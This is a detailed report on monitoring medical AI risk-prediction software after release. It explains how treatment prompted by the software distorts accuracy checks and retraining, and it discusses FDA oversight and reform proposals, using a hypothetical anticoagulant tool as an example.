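Hospitals may use the software for years after a trial ends, while their patients, their treatments and the software itself change. Somebody has to keep checking that it still works. The usual checks, which compare predictions with what happened to patients, become unreliable once doctors act on the predictions.

### An alert that looks wrong because it worked

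Hospitals and makers usually monitor four things:

- *input drift*, a change in the data that go into the model, such as older patients or a new scanner;
- the AUC on recent patients;
- calibration on recent patients;
- complaints and incident reports from staff.

FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes the agency's own research on detecting changes in inputs, monitoring outputs and finding out why performance varies. Such checks catch many faults. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, in µmol/L instead of mg/dL, every value becomes about 88 times larger, and a check on inputs would flag the change the same day.

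The trouble starts with the checks that use outcomes. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, and a model correctly predicts that 200 of them have a 40% risk of kidney failure and the other 800 a 5% risk. Before the model arrived, nobody got preventive treatment. Now the model triggers an alert for anyone above 20%, doctors treat all 200 high-risk patients, and the treatment cuts their risk to 10%. (These figures are invented.)

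| | High-risk (200) | Low-risk (800) | Total | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted kidney failures | 80 (40%) | 40 (5%) | 120 | |
| Actual number before the alerts | 80 (40%) | 40 (5%) | 120 | 0.77 |
| Actual number with the alerts | 20 (10%) | 40 (5%) | 60 | 0.57 |

As in the earlier heart-attack example, the model looks worse because its alerts led to treatment that prevented the events it predicted. Staff may also complain, because nine in ten alerts are now for patients whose kidneys never fail. In a third of these apparent false alarms, the treatment prevented kidney failure.

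Ranking hospitals by the model's accuracy would make matters worse. A hospital that ignored every alert would keep an AUC of 0.77 and rank above the hospital that prevented 60 kidney failures.

### Retraining can erase a true risk

An engineer who sees the model overestimating risk will probably retrain it on recent records. High-risk patients in those records have a 10% rate of kidney failure, so the new version predicts 10% for them. This is below the threshold, so the alerts stop.

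| Version | Trained on high-risk patients who were | Predicts for them | Alerts? | Kidney failures per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untreated | 40% | Yes | 60 |
| 2 | Treated | 10% | No | 120 |
| 3 | Untreated | 40% | Yes | 60 |

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analysed this problem in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. They show that if developers keep retraining a score on outcomes it has influenced, its predictions may end up alternating between two values, as they do here, or converging on one at which the score predicts its own effect. Better methods of fitting the model do not necessarily help, and can make its actual performance worse.

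A model's predictions can converge while doctors still undertreat patients. Suppose doctors treat high-risk patients in proportion to the predicted risk, treating 80% of them when it is 40% and 50% when it is 25%. Successive versions of the model then predict 40%, 16%, 30%, 22% and 27%, and eventually settle at 25%. At that point doctors treat half of the high-risk patients and 25% of the group have kidney failure, so the model is perfectly calibrated. But that is 50 of the 200 patients, when only 20 would have kidney failure if doctors treated them all.

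*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data its own use produces would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. In the gradual example, a 10-point change in the prediction moves the actual risk by 6 points, so each correction is smaller than the one before. With a fixed threshold, the response is abrupt and the predictions never settle.

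They also define a *performatively optimal* model, which has the lowest possible error on the data that its use produces. Having the lowest error is not the same as being best for patients. Deaths are easier to predict when nearly all patients die, so a model can reduce its error by leading doctors to withhold an effective treatment.

This matters for predetermined change control plans, which let makers retrain authorised software without a new submission. Suppose a plan lets the maker release a new version if it is better calibrated on recent patients than the current one and its AUC is no lower. Version 2 would pass because it is perfectly calibrated and ranks patients in the same order as version 1, but kidney failures would double. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that the FDA's guiding principles for these plans mention monitoring for safety but seem to focus on monitoring predictive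 performance. A plan for software that guides treatment should at least specify which risk the model is meant to predict and how the maker will deal with patients whose treatment the software influenced.

Refusing to retrain the model doesn't solve the problem either. Kidney failure might have become rarer because surgeons adopted a safer technique. The original model would then overestimate the risk, and doctors would be treating patients unnecessarily. The table would show the same fall from 40% to 10% under either explanation.

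### Monitoring that takes treatment into account

#### Record what the software showed and what doctors did

To tell the two explanations apart, a hospital needs to record, for each patient, the software's version, inputs and output, whether and when anyone saw the output, what treatment followed and when, and the outcome. Ordinary patient records often include the treatment and outcome but not whether a doctor saw the alert before treating the patient.

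Investigators can have trouble establishing which version of a model was in use, because many generative AI products will run on a model that another company supplies and may update. According to Covington, the FDA has asked which contracts and technical controls would let device makers detect and respond to such updates. If nobody recorded the date of an update, an investigator could not tell whether patients' outcomes changed before or after it.

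#### Follow the patients whom doctors did not treat

Suppose doctors act on 80% of the alerts, leaving 40 of the 200 high-risk patients untreated. If 16 of the 40 have kidney failure, the original 40% prediction still looks right and the treatment probably explains the overall fall. If only 4 do, the disease has probably become rarer.

Biostatistician Jean Feng and colleagues, including FDA statisticians, developed a way to do this continuously in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding medical interventions* (2022). Untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, so their average outcome can be misleading. Feng and colleagues instead compare outcomes with predictions among patients with similar characteristics. The comparison is valid if doctors' treatment choices for such patients are unrelated to how the patients would have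 fared untreated. If they are related, the comparison can still reveal changes in the model's accuracy, provided the resulting bias stays constant over time.

Their method uses a *CUSUM* chart, which adds up small discrepancies until the total passes a limit. Suppose a model predicts 10 events a month among 100 untreated patients, and the hospital records 14. That could easily be chance. If the hospital records 14 for four months running, it has 56 events against a predicted 40, which would seldom happen by chance.

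Feng and colleagues applied the method to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, to detect a decline in its calibration during the COVID-19 pandemic. In their simulations, a deterioration takes longer to detect when doctors trust the model too much, because few high-risk patients remain untreated. If doctors acted on 98% of the alerts in the example, only 4 of the 200 would be left to compare.

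#### Weight for treatment

The untreated patients may also differ from the treated ones in ways the records show, such as age or diabetes. A hospital can correct for this with the weights described earlier, which count an untreated patient more heavily if most similar patients got the treatment. It has to recalculate the weights regularly, because doctors' habits change as they learn to trust or ignore the alerts.

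Weighting cannot correct for factors that nobody recorded. For example, doctors may ignore an alert because the patient looks well. If the 40 patients they left untreated had a true risk of only 20%, 8 of them would have kidney failure, and the hospital would wrongly conclude that the model overstates risk by a factor of two.

#### Hide the output for a random few

A hospital can avoid this problem by calculating a score for everyone but hiding it for a small share of patients, chosen at random. Those patients get ordinary care, and their doctors may still decide to treat them.

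Suppose a larger hospital has 10,000 such patients a year, 2,000 of them high-risk, and hides the score for 5%. Without an alert, doctors treat 20% of high-risk patients.

| High-risk patients | Number | Treated | Kidney failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score shown | 1,900 | 80% | 304 (16%) |
| Score hidden | 100 | 20% | 34 (34%) |

The alerts therefore prevent kidney failure in 18 of every 100 high-risk patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 27. If the disease had become rarer and the treatment did nothing, the two rates would be about the same.

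The hospital can then estimate the effect of the treatment. Showing the score raised the share of patients treated by 60 percentage points and lowered kidney failure by 18 points. If the treatment was the only reason for the difference, it lowered the risk by 30 points (18 ÷ 0.6) among patients whose care the alert changed. Statisticians call this an *instrumental variable* analysis. It requires that the alert affects patients only through that treatment and never leads a doctor to withhold it. The first condition can easily fail. For example, the kidney alerts that Wilson and colleagues tested led doctors to order both more tests and more fluids.

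The hidden group's data can also be used for retraining, because the software has not influenced it. Its 34% rate is still a risk under current care, since doctors treated some of those patients anyway. To estimate the risk without treatment, which is 40%, a developer also has to adjust for the treatment those patients received.

Feng and colleagues compare several of these options in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023), which simulates a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. They tested three measures of performance, each on both observational and experimental data. The options differ in the assumptions they need, how easily people can interpret them and how fast they detect a problem. A maker should therefore have to specify which option it will use and justify that choice, rather than promise only to monitor performance.

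### When is it ethical to hide a prediction?

Hiding scores harms some patients if the alerts work. In the example, 18 of the 100 patients in the hidden group have kidney failure that an alert would have prevented. But a hospital that shows every score has no reliable way to detect when a retrained version has stopped working. If the alerts disappeared for all 2,000 high-risk patients, there would be 360 more cases of kidney failure a year.

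The hidden group should be no larger than necessary. *Optimal sizing of a holdout set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) weighs the harm to patients in this group against the benefit of a better model to later patients. It calculates that, for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, a group of around 10,000 would minimise cases over time. Some ethics boards would refuse to let that many women be managed without the score, even if the calculation were sound.

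The case for hiding scores is strongest when nobody knows whether the software helps, because patients whose scores are hidden then lose nothing of proven value. This is true of most products. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of those devices to a registered prospective trial. Software can also do harm, and hiding the scores would then protect these patients.

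The case for hiding the output is weak when it reveals an emergency already under way. Nobody should hide a clot that software has found on a scan, because the treatment is established and a delay could kill. If a good trial has already shown that an alert saves lives, a hospital might instead randomise only patients near the threshold, where the benefit is least certain. It could also compare patients just above the threshold with those just below it, without hiding anything. If the threshold is 20%, for example, patients with predicted risks of 19% and 21% are much alike, but only the second group triggers an alert. This comparison shows the alert's effect only for patients near the threshold.

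Ethics boards have allowed trials of alerts without individual consent when they judged the risk minimal, and the FDA has permitted such waivers since January 2024. Under a waiver, the hospital should still tell patients that it tests its software without individual consent, and it should always show scores above some very high level. An independent group should review the results hospital by hospital and have the power to stop the trial.

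### The FDA's powers after release

The FDA rarely sees data like these. Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, explain that it built its frameworks for devices that do not change. It has three main sources of information and control after release:

- *Adverse-event reports.* Makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions. Individual doctors can choose whether to report.
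- *Recalls.* Makers start nearly all of these themselves, though the FDA can order one. A software correction can count as a recall even if the product stays in use.
- *Ordered studies.* Under Section 522 of the main US law on drugs and devices, the FDA can order the maker of certain Class II and III devices to collect data after release, normally for up to 36 months. The device must meet one of several conditions, for example that its failure would probably have serious consequences for health.

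None of the three covers decision-support software that is exempt from device rules, such as the chemotherapy ranking described earlier. The FDA also seldom has the staff to use its powers widely. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025) reports that the agency has described its authority to order surveillance as limited and its resources as inadequate for a significant expansion.

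#### What recalls and reports have shown

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by delays or loss of function. The early recalls suggest that testing before release missed faults that users soon found.

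Adverse-event reports are harder to interpret. Handley, Krevat and colleagues read 429 reports about AI devices for *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024). They judged that AI might have played a part in 108 of them (25%) and that 148 (35%) contained too little information to tell. Babic, Cohen and colleagues studied reports on devices from 2010 to 2023 for *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), and concluded that the reporting system is insufficient for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective. Its categories, which suit devices that break or injure someone, fit poorly when a model gradually becomes less suited to its patients.

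People can report only the errors they notice. ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on patient safety, surveyed 124 people, mostly hospital leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. It found that 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the past year, and 35% were not sure whether they had. Errors about the effect of a treatment are especially easy to miss. If software wrongly predicts that a drug will not help a patient, and the patient dies without it, the death looks like the result of the disease. A product could harm patients this way for years without any report or recall.

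### New sources of data

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Medical Device Network reports that the agency was particularly interested in ways to detect, assess and reduce changes in performance over time.

Hospitals worried about who would do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association urged the FDA to focus on higher-risk devices, fit any new requirements into existing rules and address shortages of infrastructure and resources, 24x7 Magazine reports. AMIA, the US association for medical informatics, made the suggestion most relevant to treatment in its *Washington Download* (2025), which recommends measuring clinical outcomes, safety and usability as well as accuracy. Outcomes are the right thing to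 measure, but a hospital also needs a comparison group to know whether the software improved them.

#### TEMPO

The FDA is also running a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), which it announced in December 2025. MedTech Dive reports that companies in the pilot can offer digital health devices without premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone. The pilot is linked to a Medicare payment model that rewards companies when the health of patients with chronic conditions improves.

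Improvement alone would be weak evidence that a device works. People tend to seek help for depression when they feel worst, and many would feel better two months later without any treatment. If companies report only how much their users improved, an ineffective product could look good in TEMPO. The pilot would be much more informative if companies randomly assigned some users to start later and compared them with those who started right away.

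#### The ECRI contract

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference two weeks earlier. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI is seeking US hospitals to help develop a framework for measuring performance over time, and that Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, a blog post by a doctor (Yesil, 2026), adds that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on interactive dashboards.

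Data from many hospitals would show problems that no single hospital could detect. But dashboards that compare hospitals by accuracy alone will favour those that ignore useful alerts. Schabacker said that hospitals should decide in advance who has the authority to intervene. This is good advice for any monitoring scheme, because detecting harm achieves little if nobody has the authority to switch the software off.

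### Could better monitoring justify weaker evidence before release?

In its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if makers monitored their products closely afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice.

The argument for lighter evidence before launch is that no study can cover everything a generative system might be asked, or every later version of it, and that patients lose out while they wait for a useful product. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, makes roughly this argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also warns that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, and asks the FDA to match evidence and later controls to each product's risk. According to Pennic (2026), in *ATA Action Responds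 to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, the telehealth lobby group ATA Action calls for change control plans and "sandboxes", supervised settings where companies can try out products. The group also accepts that manufacturers should be accountable.

Groups representing doctors and other providers worry that the burden will fall on them. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups want technology companies to be responsible for the products' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. But a company already selling a product has little incentive to look for evidence against it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are "still looser than they should be" and that vendors do not always keep their products working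 well.

Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that existing guidance already lets the FDA authorise some devices while questions about their effectiveness remain, and use later data to resolve them. In her experience, the FDA has been reluctant to do so. She adds that the agency's ideas for monitoring may require new legal powers, a question it deliberately left out of its paper.

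Coleman and Pencina call testing before release "still necessary" and propose additional surveillance for devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could cause real harm. For some products, makers would repeat the original tests at lengthening intervals. For others, hospitals would pool data on errors, safety events and poor outcomes in a shared registry. The registry is a good idea, but unpredictability is the wrong criterion for claims about treatment, because a model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong about what a drug does. Repeating the original accuracy test would never reveal that error.

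#### What monitoring would have to measure

According to Lenz, the monitoring methods in the discussion paper are periodic benchmarking, clinician review of sampled outputs, and checks for declining performance. These could support the trade for a product that summarises guidelines, because a reviewer can recognise a wrong summary. None of them would show whether a predicted treatment effect is right. To check that, monitoring has to compare similar patients who did and did not get the treatment, or whose doctors did and did not see the output, preferably assigned at random.

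Monitoring also has to produce an answer soon enough to be useful. Suppose software lowers the rate of a complication from 10% to 8%, and hospitals hide its output for 5% of patients. The hospitals would need about 37,000 patients in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One hospital with 10,000 suitable patients a year would need almost four years to enrol that many, while twenty such hospitals would need about ten weeks. If the maker also claims that some patients benefit more than others, and that difference in benefit is half the size of the average effect, even the twenty hospitals would need about three years to detect it.

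Monitoring more hospitals can't shorten the wait for outcomes that take years to appear. In the trial behind Artera's hormone-therapy claim, the main difference was in metastasis within 15 years. If a company released a similar test in 2027 based on patient records and a promise to monitor it, men would be forgoing hormone therapy on its advice, and nobody would know whether that was safe until the 2040s. Releasing a test on those terms is more reasonable for antidepressants or blood-pressure drugs, where results arrive within weeks or months and a doctor can change a bad choice.

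The maker and the FDA would also have to agree before release on what happens if the results are bad or never arrive. An authorisation could expire on a fixed date unless the maker had submitted the comparison by then. Without such a deadline, the maker could keep selling the product on the original evidence while the study meant to justify its release was delayed further.

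## What could a regulator reasonably ask for each kind of claim?

A company that claims to predict how many patients will have a stroke needs different evidence from one that claims to predict how many strokes a drug will prevent. The FDA has no rule that distinguishes these claims. Researchers and lawyers have proposed reforms that might help, but they disagree about whether the agency needs better methods, clearer statements from manufacturers or a different system.

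### Proposals for reform

In *Regulatory oversight, causal inference, and safe and effective health care machine learning*, Stern and Price (2019) argue that the FDA should promote causal inference in medical machine learning. They worry that an algorithm that predicts who will benefit from a therapy may be of little use in a different setting unless its developers used causal methods, though they acknowledge that these methods cannot fully solve the problem. They also hope that the FDA's standards would spread to software it does not regulate. They do not specify which claims need causal evidence, or how much.

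More specifically, van Geloven and colleagues propose that developers state a model's intended use together with an estimand that describes the role of treatment, including whether patients were already taking it, were just starting it or might start later. They suggest adding this statement to TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for prediction models, and PROBAST, a tool for judging their risk of bias. Writing the statement would take developers very little effort. But regulators don't have to follow either document, so the FDA would need to ask developers for the statement directly.

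Kim (2026), a legal scholar, argues for a larger change in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, which is that AI should never have counted as a device. Kim reports that 96% of AI devices have come through the 510(k) route. Doctors can use a catheter's width and flow rate to judge whether it suits an unapproved use, but nobody can predict all of a drug's effects from its structure, so companies have to test it. Kim thinks that AI resembles drugs in this respect.

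Kim considers moving medical AI to the FDA's drug centre but points out that the centre would have to build expertise it could use for little else, and that frequent software updates would require awkward exceptions. In the long run Kim favours a new FDA centre for medical AI, which could curate datasets and set testing standards, although the agency is unlikely to prioritise this after its staff cuts in 2025.

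The comparison with drugs suits treatment-effect claims, but Kim does not apply it fully. Kim suggests that developers could often test new systems on shared sets of recent patient data instead of recruiting patients each time, followed by some testing in real practice. Developers could test any number of programs that detect blood clots on the same scans. But a shared set of hospital records would not show whether a predicted drug effect was right unless patients had been randomly assigned to get the drug or not.

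In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests assessing generative AI somewhat as medical boards assess doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Lenz thinks the proposed tests are essentially verification and validation under new names. A more basic difficulty for claims about treatment is that a medical licence does not show that a doctor can work out how well a drug works, because doctors learn that from trials. An examination might be enough for software that repeats trial results accurately, but if its makers claim it can predict more than the trials show, they need separate evidence for that claim.

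These proposals conflict mainly over transparency and over how much evidence to require before release. Stern and Price expect that some products will need more transparent algorithms, so that researchers can understand their recommendations. Kim considers it effectively impossible to interpret such models and would rely on testing. Kim also distrusts the FDA's record on monitoring and wants stronger evidence before release, while the FDA is considering whether to accept weaker evidence at that stage in return for more monitoring.

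The U.S. Chamber of Commerce prefers testing products on specific tasks, under a defined intended use, to certifying a general "competency". Van Geloven and colleagues also start from the intended use but would ask for more evidence. A regulator can start from the intended use without first deciding whether AI is a device, a drug or something like a doctor.

### Evidence for each kind of claim

In the table, (P) marks an entry that follows a published proposal or existing practice, and (I) marks an entry inferred from the evidence in the earlier sections.

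| Claim | Evidence before release | Wording on the label | Duty after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under current care | Stated estimand (P); discrimination and calibration in independent patients (P) | "Risk if treated as similar patients were in these years. Not for choosing treatment." (P) | Check calibration (P) and changes in how doctors treat (I) |
| Interventional claim | Stated estimand (P); accuracy tests adjusted for treatment, or data from the relevant arm of a trial (P); negative controls and sensitivity analysis (P) | "Risk if the patient does not take this drug for one year", with the main assumptions (I) | Follow patients who get the stated option, adjusting for why they got it (P) |
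| Treatment-effect claim | Stated estimand (P); predicted against observed benefit in independent randomised data (P); a new trial if no existing one covers the claim (I) | Both risks, the difference between them, and the kinds of patient not tested (I) | Randomly hide or delay some outputs where ethical (P); authorisation expires if results do not arrive (I) |
| Individual counterfactual claim | Refuse the claim, unless researchers can measure the outcome in the same patient under both options (I) | Reword it as a claim about similar patients (I) | Check that advertising does not bring the claim back (I) |

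The estimand and the limit on ordinary risk models come from van Geloven and colleagues. The tests and most of the monitoring methods come from the statistical research described earlier, where they were not proposed as a set of rules for regulators. For two established drugs that doctors prescribe to similar patients, good records and a successful imitation of an existing trial might replace new randomised data (I).

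A maker may also claim that patients do better in hospitals that use its software. Van Geloven and colleagues would ultimately test this in a randomised trial, preferably one that compares hospitals with and without the model.

### An example: software for anticoagulants

In atrial fibrillation, clots can form in the heart and cause a stroke. Anticoagulants prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding. Suppose a company has software that tells a doctor, "An anticoagulant would lower this patient's stroke risk by 7 percentage points." (The product and its results are invented.)

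#### From the claim to the estimand

This is a treatment-effect claim, but it does not name the drug, the time period or the alternative. The regulator asks the company to fill in the details:

- *Patients:* adults with atrial fibrillation who have never taken an anticoagulant.
- *Moment of use:* when the doctor is deciding whether to prescribe one.
- *Options:* a prescription for apixaban at the standard dose, or no anticoagulant.
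- *Outcome:* any stroke within one year.
- *Inputs:* age, earlier strokes, blood pressure and kidney function, all measured before the decision.

The company chooses to predict the effect of being prescribed the drug, rather than of taking it exactly as directed, because a trial that randomises prescriptions measures the first effect directly. The claim now reads: "Of 100 patients like this one, about 9 would have a stroke within a year without an anticoagulant, and about 2 if prescribed apixaban."

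#### The tests

Randomised data exist, but they do not match the claim exactly. Older trials compared warfarin, another anticoagulant, with a placebo or no treatment. AVERROES, published in 2011, compared apixaban with aspirin in 5,599 patients. Aspirin may prevent a few strokes, so AVERROES could slightly understate the benefit of apixaban over no treatment. The company could explain why aspirin makes little difference, and check its predictions against the warfarin trials too.

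Suppose it obtains the patient data from a trial of about that size and divides the patients into three equal groups by predicted benefit.

| Predicted benefit | Stroke on aspirin | Stroke on apixaban | Observed benefit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0 points (−0.1 to 2.1) |
| 2 points | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.0 points (0.6 to 3.4) |
| 7 points | 6.0% | 2.0% | 4.0 points (2.2 to 5.8) |

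The software predicts the benefit well in the middle group but overestimates it in the highest group, and aspirin's small effect is unlikely to explain the 3-point gap. In the lowest group, the prediction matches the result, but the trial was too small to rule out the possibility that the treatment has no benefit there.

#### The label

When the evidence does not support a proposed claim, the FDA's *The Least Burdensome Provisions* (2019) recommends that FDA staff and the company discuss what wording the evidence would support and the minimum extra evidence that would justify the original wording. Here the company could correct its high predictions and test the corrected predictions on a second trial, or show no figure for high-risk patients until it has done so.

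The label would give the estimand, both risks and their difference, and the name of the trial. It would also list the patients the trial excluded, such as those on dialysis, and note that the figures don't cover bleeding outside the brain. The software should show no prediction for the excluded patients. If the company wants the software to recommend treatment, the software should also predict serious bleeding, and the company should test that prediction in the same way.

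#### Is a new trial necessary?

A wrong prediction could lead to a disabling stroke, which is a reason to ask for strong evidence. But the regulator should not ask for a new trial that withholds anticoagulants from high-risk patients, because the drugs are already known to prevent strokes. The completed trials are enough evidence for patients like those who took part. If the company wants to include people whose only sign of fibrillation is a brief episode on a smartwatch, it needs randomised data on such people.

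The company might also claim that its software prevents strokes. Suppose the software raises the share of patients on apixaban from 60% to 70%, and the drug lowers their average risk of stroke from 4.5% to 1.5%. The overall stroke rate would fall from 2.7% to 2.4%. A trial would need about 87,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if it randomised hospitals rather than individual patients.

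Detecting the increase in prescribing would take only about 700 patients, again before allowing for hospitals. The regulator could accept that smaller trial as evidence that the software improves prescribing if the extra patients on apixaban resemble those in the drug trials. The company could not then claim to have measured a fall in strokes.

#### The monitoring plan

The company would keep the records described earlier, including any stroke or serious bleed within a year. It would check its predictions of risk without apixaban against what happened to untreated patients, weighting those patients to account for how doctors chose whom to treat. Hiding predictions from the doctors of high-risk patients would be hard to justify, so the company could randomly hide them only for patients whose stroke and bleeding risks are closely balanced.

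Its change control plan would specify that the software predicts risk *without an anticoagulant*, so any retraining would have to account for patients who took apixaban. The authorisation might last three years, with one year to enrol patients, one to follow them and one to analyse the results.

#### If the company claims only risk under current care

Suppose the company drops the treatment claim, and the software instead displays, "Of 100 similar patients under current care, about 3 have a stroke within a year." The company needs to show good discrimination and calibration in independent patients, and a shadow deployment would be a sensible final check. The company doesn't need randomised data, assumptions about why doctors prescribed apixaban, or hidden predictions after release.

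The label would state that three-quarters of the patients in the data took an anticoagulant. A health service could use the predicted stroke risk to plan its stroke clinics, but doctors should not use it to decide who gets apixaban. For these patients the true risk is 6% without the drug and 2% with it, so perfectly calibrated software would predict 3% when three-quarters take it. A doctor who knows that anticoagulants prevent about two-thirds of strokes might take two-thirds of 3% and expect a benefit of 2 percentage points, when the true benefit is 4.

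#### If the marketing still implies more

Suppose the company promises on its website to "find the patients who need anticoagulation", and the screen turns red when the risk is above 2%. The regulator should treat both as claims about treatment. It could let the company either remove them or submit the evidence needed for a treatment-effect claim. A disclaimer would not be enough while the red screen still signalled to doctors which patients to treat.

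The FDA can partly do this already. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* requires it to judge a device's intended use from the proposed labelling in a 510(k) review. But the head of its device centre can require a warning about another use if that use is reasonably likely and could cause harm. After clearance, the FDA can treat advertising as evidence of a new intended use. Selling a device for a new use without authorisation is illegal, and the agency can respond with a warning letter or go to court.

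Free-speech law limits what the FDA can do about claims. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned a drug salesman's conviction for promoting an unapproved use on those grounds, so the FDA has a stronger case when a claim is misleading. Kim wants Congress to let the agency refuse 510(k) clearance because of uses beyond the one the maker proposes. This would help with the red screen, but doctors could misuse almost any risk score, and the FDA might block useful ones.

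### What US law allows

The FDA could adopt most of the table without new powers. Under the U.S. Code, it needs evidence to approve or classify a device, and experts must be able to conclude from that evidence that the device will have "the effect it purports or is represented to have". The evidence should normally come from well-controlled investigations, but the agency can accept other valid scientific evidence. If a company represents its software as predicting what a drug will do, the FDA has a good legal basis for asking whether the predictions are right.

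#### The "least burdensome" duty

Since 1997 Congress has required the FDA to consider the least burdensome way for a company to support its application. The FDA interprets "least burdensome" as the minimum information that adequately answers a regulatory question, obtained in the most efficient way and at the right time. This requirement does not lower the standard for authorisation.

An AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted effect is right, so it can't replace a comparison with trial data, even though it is less burdensome. The duty to ask for the least burdensome evidence does count against demanding a new trial where a completed one would be enough. The law also requires the FDA to consider whether controls after release could reduce the evidence it needs for a PMA.

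In suitable cases, the FDA accepts historical comparisons, registries, insurance claims data and published studies instead of randomised trials. It should be careful about doing the same for claims about treatment effects. A registry can show how often a heart valve fails, but in a registry of patients with atrial fibrillation, doctors have chosen who gets the drug, so differences in outcomes between treated and untreated patients may reflect those choices rather than the drug's effect.

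A company that plans to apply for a PMA can meet with the FDA to ask what evidence of effectiveness it will need. The agency must answer in writing within 30 days of the meeting, and the answer normally binds the agency. The meeting would be a good time to agree on the estimand, before the company pays for a study that might estimate the wrong quantity.

#### The limits of 510(k)

The first product to predict the benefit of apixaban would need De Novo authorisation or premarket approval (PMA). It could not use an ordinary stroke score as its predicate, because the two have different intended uses.

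The second product is a greater concern. Once the FDA has authorised one treatment-effect tool through De Novo, a rival can use it as a predicate. If the rival tool uses different technology, it must be as safe and effective as the first and must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, but its maker might try to show this only by matching the first tool's accuracy. Kim proposes that Congress require an AI device to perform at least as well as its predicate on recent data that its maker did not use for training. That would catch outdated models, but two tools with the same accuracy could still both be wrong about the drug's effect.

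The FDA could deal with this through special controls. It could define a new device type, software that predicts the effect of a treatment, and require each manufacturer to compare predicted with observed benefit in randomised data. Under the U.S. Code, special controls can include patient registries, surveillance after release and guidelines on clinical data. This is probably the most practical reform, because the agency could make it when it authorises the first suitable product.

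#### Software outside the FDA's reach

This applies only to software that is legally a device. Even the anticoagulant tool might be exempt as decision support if doctors could review the basis for each prediction, which is easier with a short formula than with a neural network. Some consumer products also reach users without review. MedTech Dive reports that the diabetes company Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 and said the feature, which gives wellness advice, needed no regulatory submission.

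Since the 2025 court ruling on laboratory-developed tests, the FDA has had to rely mostly on the kind of influence over these tests that Stern and Price describe. Hospitals and insurers could strengthen that influence by asking for the same evidence before they buy or pay for a product, whether or not the FDA reviews it.

### Industry's objections

Device companies mostly oppose new rules for AI. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to monitor AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed warned that "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements could harm safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reports. AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association want the FDA to rely on existing quality-system rules, which already cover complaints, faulty products and surveillance after release, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*.

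The existing rules could accommodate the new checks. A company could include the comparison of treated and untreated patients in its ordinary surveillance plan, without a separate system for AI. But complaints alone would seldom reveal that a predicted treatment effect was wrong.

The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also argues that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may be less risky and may not need monitoring after release. This argument is weak when the software guides treatment, because a locked model's predictions can become wrong when a new drug arrives or doctors change whom they treat.

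The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that abrupt category lines would tempt companies to design around the boundaries instead of around the risks. The line between predicting risk and predicting benefit could create that temptation, which is a reason to judge claims by the product's screen display and advertising as well as its label. The Chamber also asks for examples of when a shadow deployment is enough. It would often be enough for a claim about risk under current care, but never for a treatment-effect claim.

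The American Hospital Association told the FDA that rural hospitals in particular may lack the staff for monitoring, MedTech Dive reports. *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* suggests that makers do checks ranging from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's class. Class is an imperfect guide, because a risk score and a treatment-effect tool can both be Class II but need different checks. Makers could pay for the analysis, but they would still need hospitals to record who saw a prediction and what treatment followed.

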